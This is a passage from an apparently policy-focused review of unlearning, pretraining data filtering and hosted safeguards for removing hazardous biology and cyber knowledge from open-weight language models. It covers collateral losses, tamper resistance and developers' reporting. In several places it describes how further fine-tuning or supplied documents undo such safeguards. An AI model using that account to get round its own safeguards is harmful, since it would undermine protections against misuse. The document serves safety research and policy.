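| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 | 58.6 → 56.6 | 11% |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 56.1 | 43% |
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 | 58.6 → 50.8 | 84% |

Mathematics looks unaffected partly because the model knew little of it before unlearning. The model lost almost all its knowledge of jurisprudence, which is unsurprising because law is hard to separate from the theory of law. A regulator can expect similar losses in related subjects wherever the hazardous subject has no clear boundary.

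Li and colleagues think hazardous knowledge is easier to separate from harmless knowledge in biology than in cybersecurity. A developer could remove the history of bioweapons programmes, for example, with little effect on research into treatments, whereas most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. They therefore recommend WMDP's biology questions as the more useful guide for unlearning, and its cybersecurity questions mainly for measurement. This distinction is sensible, but it rests on their judgement, and RMU's damage to introductory virology suggests that current algorithms remove harmless knowledge even where it can be separated from hazardous knowledge.

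Removing hazardous knowledge could also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues point out that a model that knows nothing about a type of software vulnerability may fail to notice it or may write code that contains it. They also suggest that a model that no longer knows one chemical synthesis could come up with another that is harder to detect. They cite no experiment demonstrating this, so it is a possibility to test for.

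Structured access answers part of the objection, because a developer could publish an unlearned version openly and offer the original to approved users through a hosted service. Defenders that can't send their data to another company, such as some hospitals and security teams, would still have only the weaker version. Some uses also differ only in intention. Roger's example is that students practising in hacking competitions need the same knowledge as criminals attacking real systems. He doesn't think removal can help in such cases, and doubts that anything can.

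### Knowledge from documents, search and inference

A model can use hazardous information it never learned if someone puts that information in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar privacy problem, in which a model retrained without a patient's records infers something about her health after a user supplies her address and other details.

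Search tools make this more pressing, because a model may find the documents by itself. The best reply is that finding and using the right documents takes expertise. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than other people at searching the web for answers in their field, and think the same is plausible for models. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this in large models. A useful experiment would give a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same search tools and the same long, realistic but harmless task, then measure how much further the unfiltered model gets. If both did equally well, removing stored knowledge would offer little protection against anyone with an internet connection.

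A standard could also require a model to resist using hazardous documents supplied to it. Circuit breaking provided some resistance in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, but further training undid it, and Casper and colleagues describe tamper-resistant protection against this kind of misuse as an unsolved problem. For now, a certificate could justifiably cover only the knowledge stored in the model, not its use of supplied documents.

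A capable model may also infer what its developers removed. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models drew general conclusions from scattered pieces of training data, and ask whether dangerous capabilities could emerge this way from text that had passed a filter. Roger's distinction between kinds of knowledge is the most useful reply. Much of virology consists of laboratory findings, such as what a particular mutation does, which a model could rarely recover by reasoning alone. Attack strategies are easier to work out from general knowledge. Roger accepts that AIs will be able to work out more over time, and that removing knowledge won't contain a radically superhuman AI. So a pass for one model shouldn't carry over to its more capable successor, even if the developer removed the same material from both.

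### Other models

Removing hazardous knowledge from one model does not stop an attacker who can download an equally capable model that still has it. This objection is weaker when the new model is clearly more capable than existing open-weight models. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best private ones by 6 to 12 months, and they say it is still uncertain how much risk open weights add beyond what private models already pose.

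A standard would do the most good if it covered every new open-weight model that is more capable than earlier ones. It would also need wide support, because a single developer who ignored it could give everyone access to a model that still has the hazardous knowledge. Older models would stay in circulation even if every developer complied, although they would become less useful to an attacker relative to other sources of help as those improved.

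Li and colleagues recommend other measures that work whichever model an attacker uses, including screening orders for synthetic DNA and overseeing automated laboratories more closely. These also protect against people who learned what they needed from a textbook. They are a good reason not to put too much effort into removing knowledge from one model, but they can fail, and removing information about how to evade them from a model would make failure less likely.

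### Unlearning, filtering and hosted safeguards

A standard could require pretraining data filtering instead of unlearning, or it could require a hosted service with filters, monitoring and checks on customers.

| | Unlearning | Pretraining data filtering | Hosted safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester examines | The finished model, before and after tampering | The data and filter, and then the finished model | The whole service, including its staff's response to misuse |
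| Use on an existing model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Protection after the weights are public | Weak with current methods | Stronger for some subjects | None |
| Remedy for a failed test before release | Another unlearning run | Possibly a new pretraining run | New filters or rules |
| Access for approved users | Needs a second model | Needs a second model | One model can serve both groups |

Hosted safeguards are the best choice when the weights stay private. The company can refuse a suspicious customer, help a trusted one and change its rules as soon as someone finds a weakness. Testers would have to examine the service repeatedly because it keeps changing, and a pass would no longer apply if someone stole the weights. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter usually has to contain knowledge of a subject to block it, so the hazardous knowledge stays somewhere in the system.

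For open-weight models, filtering is better supported by evidence than unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood far more additional training than models with safeguards added afterwards. The filter's developers produced that result, and O'Brien and Casper also co-wrote the paper on open problems, so an independent replication would be valuable. But Casper and colleagues cite one study in which filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, and another in which it failed to produce durable safeguards for a niche scientific topic. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, but model cards often omit how much data the developer removed, which makes comparison difficult.

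Filtering also gives a tester something to inspect besides the model's behaviour. If records show that the developer removed nearly all documents on a subject, the tester has a reason to expect the model to be ignorant of it that doesn't depend on which attacks they tried. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could prove a developer left certain data out of training without revealing the rest. These methods still take far too much computation for models with billions of parameters, so for now a tester would have to see the data or trust the developer. The main practical drawback of filtering is that a developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run. Roger adds that experiments on smaller models are an imperfect guide to what will happen.

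Unlearning is the only one of these that can change what an existing model knows before its weights become public. It is also useful for material that filtering missed. But the unlearning process doesn't offer similar reassurance. A record of the loss function and the number of steps doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, so the case for passing a model would rest entirely on testing it afterwards.

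The fairest standard would require the same outcome whatever method a developer chose. Filtered and unlearned models would be tested with the same questions and given the same further training, and documented filtering would count as additional evidence. The standard's wording would also matter. Bogen and colleagues argue that suppressing a model's output probably won't satisfy a law that demands the removal of particular training data, while a law that only restricts output may not require any change to the weights. They doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full compliance, and advise judges and policymakers to form reasonable expectations of what a developer's best efforts can achieve.

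### What developers report

Few developers of open-weight models report doing anything like this. Of the organisations that had released models in 2025, Casper and colleagues took the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They read the documents published with each organisation's most downloaded model from that year, up to mid-October.

| Safeguard | Models whose documents mention it, out of 10 |
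|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 |
| Unlearning or other training to resist tampering | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Ways to trace the model and its descendants | 0 |

The six models in the top row are Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Granite-3.3 and Phi-4. The descriptions for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 are at most three sentences long, and for some of the six, the description is about choosing data for later safety training rather than filtering the pretraining data. Only gpt-oss, for which OpenAI published a separate paper on adversarial fine-tuning, has tampering tests.

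Casper and colleagues note that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it, and they didn't assess how well any of the safeguards worked. The absence of any reported unlearning still matters for a standard, because outside testers can't check a safeguard they don't know about. Developers may not use unlearning, they may use it without reporting it, or the methods may not yet be good enough to be worth using. The results of outside tests make the last explanation plausible.

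The survey covers companies' documents but not official ones, so it does not establish whether the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, NIST, ISO/IEC, the national AI safety institutes or the International AI Safety Report 2026 require or recommend unlearning. It also does not establish whether any developer's 2026 safety framework or model card reports using it. Li and colleagues' hope of informing NIST's framework is not evidence that NIST has taken up the idea.
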